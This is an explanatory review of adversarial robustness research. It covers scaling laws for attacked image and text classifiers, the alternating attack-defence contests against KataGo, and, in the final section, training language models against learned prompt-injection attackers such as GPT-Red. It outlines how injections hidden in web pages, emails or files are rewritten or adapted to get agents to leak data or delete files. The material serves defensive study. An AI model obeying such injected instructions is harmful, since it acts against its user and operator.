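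By one estimate, reaching human accuracy on adversarially perturbed images would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024.

The predicted ceiling depends on the formula as well as the data. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a plain power law, which has no remaining loss, and a more complicated formula in which poor data causes overfitting sooner. For images with an FID of 1.76 and a budget of 10²⁵ operations, the plain power law predicts a loss of 0.50, the main formula 0.61 and the overfitting formula 0.63. The same straight line converts these to accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The largest run behind the main fit used less than 3 × 10²⁰ operations, so all three predictions go far beyond the evidence, and the conclusion that robustness grows slowly is safer than any particular ceiling.

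### Attacked images that fool people

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong. It could also be real if some attacked images no longer match their labels, because no classifier could be expected to get those right. Bartoldson and colleagues checked for such images among the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that their best network misclassified.

Three members of the research team, along with GPT-4, labelled every attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later labelled the unaltered versions. They were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. In one case, the attack had made a horse look like a dog.

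To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right. This gives an average accuracy of 90.46%, close to the formula's 89.8%. So people no longer chose the original label for roughly 10% of attacked images.

Some of these errors could be careless mistakes or unlucky guesses, so an image still counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. The rest of the invalid images showed no clear object.

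Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The benchmark therefore makes the network look further from human performance than it is. A gap remains because 1,902 of the network's errors were on images that people could still recognise.

The close match between 90.46% and 89.8% is weaker support for the ceiling than it appears. The three raters belonged to the team that had made the prediction. The images were also designed to fool one particular network, and earlier work found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more often. Attacks on a more robust network might therefore produce more invalid images, which would lower that network's ceiling. A benchmark that rejected invalid images could have a ceiling much closer to 100%, and Bartoldson and colleagues recommend designing attacks that have to preserve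 the label.

Reznik and colleagues later found that robust classifiers do not divide images into categories as people do. The shared mistakes also qualify this finding, because they occur on images within eight units per pixel of a real photograph.

### Image studies since 2024

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slow since then, as expected from the formula. Bunzel took 98 models for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 from RobustBench, and the most robust of them is the network with MeanSparse, which has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' record-holder. Its score under the attack adapted to MeanSparse is slightly below the record-holder's score under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model.

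*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses an image generator both to produce training images and to guide the classifier during training with the generator's internal features. Adding this guidance improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. In tests with up to 50 million synthetic images, the amount of data still mattered, but the features helped the classifier make better use of what the generator had learned.

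Network size is also linked to resistance against changes that do not come from gradients, such as masks and image corruptions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits this line to a range of vision models, where x is the number of weights:

attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(x)

A model with ten times as many weights therefore has an average attack success rate about 13 percentage points lower. But the models differ in many ways besides size, so this correlation doesn't show how much enlarging a given model would change its rate.

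### Language models without adversarial training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, asked the same questions about text. Most of their experiments used Pythia, a family of ten language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so they differ almost only in size. They replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two labels, and the resulting models had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights. They also tested Qwen2.5, a newer family, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

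The models had six classification tasks:

- Is an email spam?
- Is a film review positive?
- Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful?
- Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless?
- Do two passwords match?
- Which of two words is longer?

A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests. Classification is useful here because even very small models can do most of the tasks well, and a program can check whether an attack worked.

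All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the input. One tries random tokens, another uses the model's gradients to guide its search, and the third builds the string token by token without gradients. The attack success rate here is the share of inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. The gradient-guided attack succeeded on almost 100% of film reviews against the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20% against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference.

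Chance is part of the reason. In *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (July 2024), Howe, Zajac and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning from different random starting points and from different late stages of pre-training. Robustness varied at least as much between these repetitions as between models that differed tenfold in size.

On the refusal task, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had already received safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

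### Language models with adversarial training

In each round of their adversarial training, a program attacks 200 training examples using the current model and adds the results to a growing pool. The model then trains on 1,000 examples, a mix of clean ones and attacked ones from the pool. The attack becomes stronger from round to round, because a model that has trained for a while easily resists the early version.

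After five rounds of adversarial training, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round takes more compute on a larger model, so they used more compute overall. In the 2024 experiments, for instance, eight rounds on a model with 17.6 million weights gave better robustness than four rounds on one with 44.7 million, and used slightly less compute.

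*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) fits a scaling law to the public data from this work. Canale registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes. The law estimates how much adversarial training is needed to reduce the success rate of the gradient-guided attack on the spam task to 10%. Across eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion weights, the compute needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of weights (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). The number of training examples needed fell as N^−0.42.

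A model ten times as large needs about four times as much compute for adversarial training (10^0.60 = 4.0), but only about 38% as many examples. Pre-training a Pythia model ten times as large takes ten times the compute. As models grow, adversarial training compute therefore falls relative to pre-training compute, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest, even though it rises in absolute terms.

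The exponent may be too low. To keep total compute similar across sizes, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for as few as 5. The attack therefore strengthened more slowly for the small models, which probably inflated their compute requirements. Canale also fitted the four smallest models alone, since these had the same number of rounds, but the interval, −0.37 to 0.87, was too wide to show whether the exponent is too low.

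### Comparing attack and defence compute

An attacker can spend more compute too, and attack success rose smoothly with it in every family, with and without adversarial training. To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues took the versions of each model saved after successive rounds and calculated two numbers for each version:

- Defence compute is everything spent on adversarial training up to that point, including the search for attacked examples.
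- Attack compute is what an attacker has to spend per input to succeed on 2% of inputs.

Plotted on logarithmic axes, attack compute against defence compute had a slope below 1 for every size of model. A slope of 1 would mean that whenever the defender doubles their compute, the attacker has to double theirs to keep the same success rate. If the slope were 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only 1.4 times as much (2^0.5 = 1.41). So on any given model, the attacker succeeds more often when both sides increase their compute at the same rate.

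Larger models shift the comparison in the defender's favour because attacks on them require more compute. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large adversarially trained model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

That projection compares the defender's compute, which is used once in training and then protects every input, with the attacker's, which is used again for each input. An attacker who needs only one success has an easier task than one who needs thousands. However, an attacker trying to get one particular email through a filter would usually need more compute than the 2% threshold implies. A better attack algorithm could lower the line at any time, and a more efficient defence, such as training on perturbed internal values, could raise it.

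When another language model writes the attacks, their success depends more on the gap in ability between the two models than on the size of either. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs and found that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker.

### Attacks not used in training

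Defenders seldom know which attack they will face. Howe and colleagues found that training on the gradient-guided attack also protected models against the weaker attack, which builds its string without gradients. This protection carried over equally well at every model size.

Training on a weak attack was much less useful against a strong one. After training on random tokens, the success rate of the gradient-guided attack fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, and larger models benefited less. In Canale's analysis, no version of any model trained this way reduced the rate to 10%, and the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%.

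The 2024 experiments had suggested the opposite about model size. After four rounds of training on random tokens, the gradient-guided attack succeeded less than 25% of the time on models with more than 100 million weights, but it still succeeded almost 70% of the time on smaller models after ten rounds. That test used a much weaker version of the attack, with 10 iterations instead of 128, which may explain the difference.

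Howe and colleagues also tested the defence by moving the added string, which always came at the end of the input during training. When they placed it nine-tenths of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving. When they placed it at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, though they ran this more compute-intensive test only once per model. The slope of the comparison between attack and defence was also worse for the defender when the attack was unfamiliar.

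### Compute spent when the model answers

Reasoning models can also use more compute by reasoning for longer before they answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without adversarial training for the tasks. In many cases the attack success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time increased, but there were important exceptions.

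Wu, Xiang and their co-authors (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, 2025) also found that more reasoning made smaller open models more robust, as long as the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. The benefit therefore depends partly on hiding information from the attacker, as indirect robustness does, and they point out that attackers may be able to extract hidden reasoning or exploit a model's use of tools.

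Training and extra inference compute may also work best together. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra inference compute helps against attacks when training has prepared the model to apply its security rules to unfamiliar inputs. Its experiments with strong attacks that combine images and text broadly supported this, and showed large gains in robustness from relatively little extra compute.

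### Images and text compared

Adversarial training works better at larger scale for both image classifiers and language models, but only against attacks close to those used in training. In both fields, a smaller model trained for longer can be more robust for the same compute. Bartoldson and colleagues improved on the CIFAR-10 record with a network less than a third as large, and small Pythia models reached a given robustness with fewer operations than large ones.

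The image and text results differ most in how much robustness is achievable. The best CIFAR-10 network fails on about a quarter of attacked images, while text classifiers of every size reached attack success rates below 5% without losing clean accuracy. This is partly because an image attack changes the pixels that show the object, so it can destroy the evidence for the correct label, while the text attacks leave the original email or review intact and add a few tokens. Howe and colleagues designed two tasks so that the added tokens could not change the correct answer, and checked samples from the other tasks by hand. Their tests therefore have no equivalent of the invalid images, and no similar reason to expect a robustness ceiling well below 100%.

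The test was also easier for the text classifiers. They had two possible labels instead of ten, and the attacker had to search among whole tokens instead of following gradients through continuous pixel values. The attack success rate fell below 5% against one search of limited length, but in the same experiments it rose again when the attacker searched for longer.

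## What alternating attack and defence can guarantee, and the evidence from Go

Most attacks on image classifiers follow a fixed formula. A developer can instead train a second network to attack the model, and then train the model to withstand it. How well the model then withstands attackers it didn't train against is a separate question from whether attacks transfer between networks.

The phrase "indirect robustness" originally referred only to the weak transfer of multi-step examples between image classifiers. Kurakin and colleagues used it this way in 2016, and their experiments had no attacker that could learn. Some of the most detailed evidence on attackers that do learn comes from the board game Go.

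### Three ways to train against an attack

In the 2016 training, a program computed new attacks from the network's current weights before every update. The attacks had no weights of their own, so they could not lag behind the defender or carry over flaws from earlier in training. Their quality depended on the formula used to compute them. Mądry and colleagues' restarts suggested that PGD comes close to the worst case for small changes to images.

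Alternating training uses two networks, an attacker and a defender. The developer freezes the defender while the attacker learns to beat it, then freezes the attacker while the defender learns to resist, and repeats both steps for several rounds. Each new attacker usually starts from the previous one's weights. This saves compute, but it may bias the new attacker toward the same kind of attack.

In self-play, attacker and defender train at the same time, each rewarded for beating the other. Neither has to wait for the other to finish, but both learn against an opponent that keeps changing. In board games, a single network usually plays both sides, so it trains only against opponents that are as strong as itself and choose moves the same way.

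### The argument that alternation protects only indirectly

In alternating training, the defender learns from the attacks its opponent finds. If the opponent finds only a narrow set of attacks, and the defence does not generalise beyond that set, the defender can beat its opponent every time and still lose to a new attacker trained from scratch against the frozen defender. Alternation would then protect the model only indirectly, because winning attacks would still exist and the model would be safe only from attackers who fail to find them.

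*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) defines a player's exploitability as how much more the best possible opponent wins against that player than it would against perfect play. Researchers can calculate exploitability for some small games but not for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Any attacker they train gives only a lower limit on it. Beating one opponent therefore cannot establish robustness to all the others, however good the training was.

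A defender's results can also differ greatly between attackers. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) reports that one defender in a cyber-defence benchmark averaged −187 against the standard attacker and −1,116 against another, called Wrecker (lower scores are worse). *Position* (2025) claims more generally that defences respond to specific attacks and typically do not resist others. How much this matters for alternation depends on how narrow the opponent's attacks are and how far the defence generalises, which only experiments can settle.

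### A game with three attacks and three defences

A small example shows how alternation can go on for ever without making progress. Suppose the attacker can choose among three attacks and the defender among three defences. The table gives the attack success rate, here the share of attempts that succeed:

| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Attack B | 50% | 10% | 90% |
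| Attack C | 90% | 50% | 10% |

If the defender starts with Defence 1, the attacker's best reply is Attack C, which succeeds 90% of the time. The best reply to C is Defence 3, and the best reply to Defence 3 is B. The best reply to B is Defence 2, and the best reply to Defence 2 is A. The best reply to A is Defence 1, so the cycle starts again. Each new defence cuts the latest attack's success rate from 90% to 10%, but there is always another attack that succeeds 90% of the time against it.

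The defender does better by choosing one of the three defences at random, with equal probability, for each attempt. Each attack then succeeds (10 + 90 + 50) / 3 = 50% of the time, provided the attacker cannot see which defence was chosen. An attacker who chooses among the three attacks in the same way also succeeds 50% of the time against every defence. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so these two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

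Fictitious play, a method from 1951, can find this equilibrium. Each side replies to the average of all its past opponents instead of only the latest one, as *OpenSpiel* (2019) describes. When choices tie, suppose the defender takes Defence 1 and the attacker takes Attack A. The rounds then go as follows:

| Round | Defence added | Attack added | Highest success rate against the average defence |
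|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | C | 90% |
| 2 | 3 | B | 70% |
| 3 | 2 | A | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | C | 60% |
| 5 | 3 | B | 58% |
| 6 | 2 | A | 50% |

In round 2, for example, the defender has seen only Attack C, so it adds Defence 3. Against an equal mixture of Defences 1 and 3, Attack A succeeds 30% of the time, B 70% and C 50%, so the attacker adds B. After n rounds, no attack succeeds against the average defence more than 50 + 40/n percent of the time. After 100 rounds that limit is 50.4%, so the average defence's exploitability has fallen from 40 percentage points to 0.4.

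The newest defence, used alone, is still as exploitable as the one in round 1, so a developer who runs fictitious play and then deploys only the last defender loses the benefit. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) likewise distinguishes fictitious play, which returns the average of all past policies (rules for choosing moves), from ordinary independent learning, which returns the last one.

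### What changes with large networks

The example relies on assumptions that fail for large networks. Each side can look up its exact best reply in the table, but a network trained by trial and error finds only an approximate one and may miss the most damaging attack. Averaging is also harder. The developer can store every past defender and pick one at random, or train another network to imitate the average, which introduces further errors. *XDO* (2021) describes an imitation method called neural fictitious self-play, in which one network learns the best reply while another learns from a record of past replies.

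The number of strategies matters too. Each round, double oracle, a relative of fictitious play, replies to the equilibrium of the strategies found so far. It finishes after at most as many rounds as there are strategies, but Go has far too many strategies for that limit to be useful. Fictitious play may also be slow. Karlin's conjecture concerns whether it always converges reasonably fast, and *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) describes this as one of game theory's oldest open problems.

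No defence in the table resists all three attacks, but a large network that trains on A, B and C together may learn to. Alternation would then make lasting progress, and the developer could safely deploy the last defender alone. The example shows only that progress against the latest opponent can be illusory.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program at the time of these studies, learned by self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from those suggestions. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that the program's strength depends in part on how many moves the search evaluates, called visits.

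Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule against such passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

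A new attacker, trained against the patched version, found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, it still won 72% of 50 games. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer.

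The attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet human amateurs beat the attacker, so wins in Go can form a circle, as in the table. Earlier work had argued that such circles become rarer as players improve. Self-play had made KataGo superhuman on average without removing its weakness to this attacker.

### Adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker had won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the defended networks, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

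Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest against later versions. The table gives the attackers' win rates at two levels of KataGo's search. Compute is each attacker's total training compute as a share of KataGo's, and a dash means that no figure is given:

| KataGo version | Cyclic attacker | Compute | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
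| June 2022, before the defence | Original | 10% | 97% | – |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 13% | 47% | – |
| December 2023 | May 2023 attacker, trained further | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | May 2023 attacker, trained separately | 9% | 75% | 56% |

The defence worked well against attacks included in its training. In February 2024, the developer added positions from the December attacker, and that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The last attacker in the table then needed only the equivalent of 293 days of further training on one V100, a data-centre GPU, to beat the new version. Attackers' win rates at 4,096 visits did not decline steadily as KataGo's adversarial training continued, although the attackers also differed in how they trained.

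Tseng and colleagues also found a non-cyclic weakness. They trained an early version of the original attacker, from before it learned the cyclic method, against the December 2023 network. It learned to create a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo expects to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the move, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits and was trained with 6% of the compute used to train KataGo. After the developer added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

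### Nine rounds of alternating training

KataGo's developers had added particular positions by hand. To cover more attacks, Tseng and colleagues automated the process. They started with the 2022 KataGo and the original cyclic attacker, and ran nine rounds:

1. Train the defender, with 18% of its games against the latest frozen attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary strength.
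2. Freeze the defender once its win rate stops improving.
3. Train the attacker against the frozen defender, raising the defender's visits as the attacker improves.
4. Stop when the attacker wins often enough or the round has used its share of compute, and pass the attacker to the next round.

Using 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on, and the last defender also beat every earlier attacker. Unlike in the three-by-three game, old attacks did not become effective again. Tseng and colleagues think this is because the training data still included games from all previous rounds.

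The ninth attacker, which no defender had trained against, beat the last defender in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its total training compute was 26% of the defender's. The attacker's total includes every attacker it was descended from, and the defender's includes the attackers that helped train it. Someone who already had the eighth attacker would have needed only the final 1,005 GPU-days of training, less than 4% of the defender's total.

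The side that trains last in an alternating contest has an advantage, so the ninth attacker's success is less surprising than it sounds. A tenth defender would probably have learned to beat it within weeks on a single GPU. More importantly, a successful attack was still practical to find after nine rounds of defence.

Alternating attack and defence also made the defender somewhat weaker at ordinary play. With both programs at 4,096 visits, the last defender lost 66% of its games against the KataGo network it had started from.

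### Attackers from outside the alternation

A real attacker would not have the defender's private series of sparring partners. To imitate someone who sees only the finished model, Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers against the last defender. Neither was a fresh attacker in the strictest sense, because both started from versions of the original KataGo attacker instead of random weights. But they had no access to the intermediate defenders, and no defender had trained against them. These are all three attackers' win rates against the last defender:

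| Attacker | Started from | Compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | Eighth attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| "Atari" | Early version of the original | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| "Stall" | Finished original | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

In Go, a stone is in atari if the opponent can capture it on the next move. The atari attacker leaves many of its stones in atari while the defender builds a ring with narrow gaps. The attacker then threatens to cut the ring at one of the gaps. The defender closes the gap instead of capturing a stone, as it should, and loses the whole ring. The stall attacker begins by passing several times, then uses another form of the cyclic attack.

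Both attackers beat the defender at 512 visits, so its wins over its training opponents had not made it robust. At 4,096 visits, they mostly failed. The original attacker had won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo at that level, so the alternating training does seem to have made the defender harder for an outsider to beat. The ninth attacker's wins at 65,536 visits prove that winning strategies exist even there, but the two outside attackers did not find them. The last defender therefore has something like indirect robustness at high search.

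It is hard to say how long that protection would last. The atari attacker trained against the last defender for about 1,240 GPU-days and had stopped improving by the end. But the original attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. All three attackers in the table trained against defenders that used at most 512 visits, and only the ninth attacker's strategy carried over to much higher visit counts. Tseng and colleagues suggest that its extra training or different starting point may explain this, and they do not conclude that the defender is safe at high visit counts.

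### Narrow attacks and poor generalisation

The experiments support the claim that the opponent in alternating training finds a narrow set of attacks. All nine attackers used the cyclic method. They varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, but never found anything like the gift attack, which came from a different starting point and a different KataGo network. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 were much less successful than the others once their defenders searched a little. Tseng and colleagues think these attackers got stuck improving the first approach that worked at all, since the ninth attacker later beat the same defenders.

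The defence did not generalise well even within the narrow set. The nine attacks look nearly the same to a person, and anyone who can beat one could almost certainly beat them all, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. Each defender learned to handle the rings in its training games but could still lose to a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks' internal representations of these positions do not carry over smoothly from one variation to another.

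They also suspect that self-play caused the original weakness. In self-play, both sides are equally strong and evaluate positions the same way, so there is little incentive to explore unusual positions. The player can then settle on a method of judging which groups are safe that works in ordinary games but fails on rings.

KataGo's developer had proposed another cause, the network's convolutional architecture. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so they might learn a local test for safe groups that fails on very large ones. Tseng and colleagues tested this with their third defence, a vision transformer trained to play Go. They estimated that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. A retrained cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. The compute comparison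 is less favourable to the attacker here, because its total was 4.7 times the transformer's, most of it used earlier to train the original attacker.

Combining convolutional and transformer layers may still help. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained such a network on human games, then started 720 games from positions that already contained a ring. The original cyclic attacker succeeded in 24% of them, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network. This measures resistance to a fixed attacker, and Tseng and colleagues' work shows how much such a result can change when the attacker is retrained. KataGo has since released its own transformer network. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but that claim is about ordinary analysis, not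 play against a trained attacker.

### More rounds

Nine rounds may have been too few. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls it a positive sign that defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy, and training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against the rest. Wang, Gleave and colleagues had also found that an attacker needed more compute to raise its win rate by the same amount against a defended KataGo than against an undefended one. They thought that much more adversarial training might make KataGo impractical to exploit.

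The obstacle is the compute needed to find attacks. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Each round of attack took between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days, but the rounds had no consistent stopping rule, so it is unclear from these figures whether attacks were becoming harder to find. Tseng and colleagues recommend developing attack methods that need less compute. One possibility is to perturb the defender's internal values during training, which avoids having to find a real sequence of moves that produces the failure.

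Researchers have also tried alternating attack and defence on language models. In *RvB* (2026), four rounds raised the share of attacks blocked from 0% to 45%, so more than half still succeeded.

### Populations of opponents

Another proposal, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), is to keep every policy trained so far and train against many opponents at once. After each round, the program has all the attackers play all the defenders and records the results in a table like the one above. It calculates the equilibrium mixture for each side, trains a new attacker against the mixture of defenders and a new defender against the mixture of attackers, and adds both to the collection. In the three-by-three game, this would stop the cycling once the program had found all six strategies.

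According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), PSRO converges to an equilibrium as long as each side keeps adding new policies. This condition matters a great deal in Go. The last defender already beat all nine attackers used in its training, so a collection of old opponents would not have saved it. It needed opponents with attacks nobody had found yet, and PSRO finds those through the same kind of trial-and-error training that took so much compute in the Go study.

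Better algorithms could reduce the number of rounds. *Self-Play PSRO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds an approximately optimal mixed policy in each round, as well as the usual best reply. In experiments, it tended to converge much faster than an earlier version of PSRO, and in many games it needed only a few rounds. Work on these methods continues, for example in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026). Tseng and colleagues suggested using PSRO to discover cyclic attacks automatically and train networks to resist them, but did not test it.

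### Broader search

The attackers could also search more widely. In the Go study, changing the starting point was enough to produce the gift attack, so a developer might start many attackers from different versions, or from random weights, and train the defender on the attacks they find. The developer should keep some attackers out of training and use them only as a test. Beating these would be better evidence of the defender's robustness than another win over its regular opponent, though that evidence would still be limited by the compute the test attackers had.

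Deeper search by the defender during play lowered every attacker's win rate somewhat, but it helped most against attacks that were already weak. The atari attacker could no longer win at 8,192 visits. The original attacker still won most of its games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

In all of these defences, the defender stays fixed after deployment, which gives an attacker unlimited time to study it. Tseng and colleagues also propose updating the defender while an attacker is still learning to beat it. This would use the defender's main advantage, since the Go defenders learned to beat each new attack in far less time than the attackers took to find one. But it would work only if the operator notices the attack during its development, which the operator can't do if the attacker practises on a private copy.

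## Language models trained against a learned attacker

Developers also train language models against learned attackers, mostly to protect them from prompt injection. Prompt injections are instructions planted in material a model reads, meant to make it act against its user or operator. In a direct injection, someone chatting with the model types instructions that conflict with those of the company running the service. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else. Indirect injections matter most for agents, language models that use tools such as a browser or an email account. A successful injection can make an agent send out private data or delete files.

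### Why fixed sets of attacks wear out

The obvious defence is to collect injections that have worked and reward the model for resisting them. But any collection is limited, and the model can learn what those attacks look like without learning to tell its user's wishes from a stranger's. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, tested three existing defences for this weakness. They took 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and travel. They rewrote each attack to look like part of the user's work and to delay the harmful step, but kept its goal, its position and the tool it misused. These are the numbers of attacks that succeeded, out of 48:

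| Defence | Original attacks | Rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 3 | 10 |
| TSGuard | 4 | 26 |
| PIGuard | 7 | 16 |

Meta-SecAlign trains the model itself to ignore injections, while the other two defenses add a separate component that checks what the agent reads or does. All three relied partly on how the attacks looked.

An attacker can also revise an injection after seeing how the agent responds. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and recorded the most successful attack on each. On average, the agent carried out the attacker's task in 21.7% of cases under fixed attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. However, the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable,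 which probably explains part of the difference. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attackers had defeated many published defences.

Google DeepMind took an intermediate approach with Gemini in 2025. Its researchers ran automated attacks that adapted to the model, then fine-tuned Gemini on the prompt injections that worked. This made adaptive attacks less successful but did not stop them. OpenAI's researchers later grouped the Gemini work with earlier efforts that either prompted an ordinary model to attack or trained an attacker on narrow goals in a few settings.

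### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI trained its own attacker, GPT-Red, on a much wider range of tasks. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe building it for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. They used self-play with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

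Most of the training environments came from tasks that OpenAI already used to teach its models ordinary skills, including web research, email, calendars and programming. A program interrupts the defender partway through a task and lets the attacker edit one item, such as a search result, the body of an email or a set of unimportant files. In some environments the attacker has to hide its instructions in an image. For direct injections, the defender has a rule that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker writes a lower-priority message to try to make the defender break it.

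One round of training goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attack and the item the attacker may edit.
2. The attacker sees limited information about the task, usually the user's latest message and the original version of that item.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises the draft, as often as its limits allow.
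4. It submits a final attack. Programs and other language models check that the attack is valid, and an invalid one scores zero.
5. The defender resumes its task with the final attack in place.
6. The attacker scores if it reached its goal. The defender scores for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Without the validity checks, the attacker would learn to win by altering things that no real attacker controls. For example, an attacker who owns a web page can change its text but not the way the agent's search tool works. The checks can also require the altered item to keep its normal format or stay below a certain length.

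In other respects GPT-Red has more information than most real attackers. It cannot read the defender's weights, but after a trial it sometimes receives a full record of what the defender did, and often the probability the defender assigned to each token. Repeated trials also help. With the same number of queries, an attacker that revised its drafts succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

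Early runs used a single defender, and the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including some very robust to different kinds of attack. In one experiment, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed each successful attack on the other eight, and many did not transfer. This was welcome because it meant the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses, whereas for image classifiers, weak transfer suggested that an attack had overfitted to its source network.

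GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Training it took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning OpenAI uses to turn a pre-trained model into one of its recent GPT-5 products. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

Smaller experiments with direct injections compared three attackers: an ordinary model instructed to attack, the same kind of model with the ability to test its drafts, and a model trained by self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to attacks held out of training. An attacker trained against a frozen defender was effective mainly against that defender.

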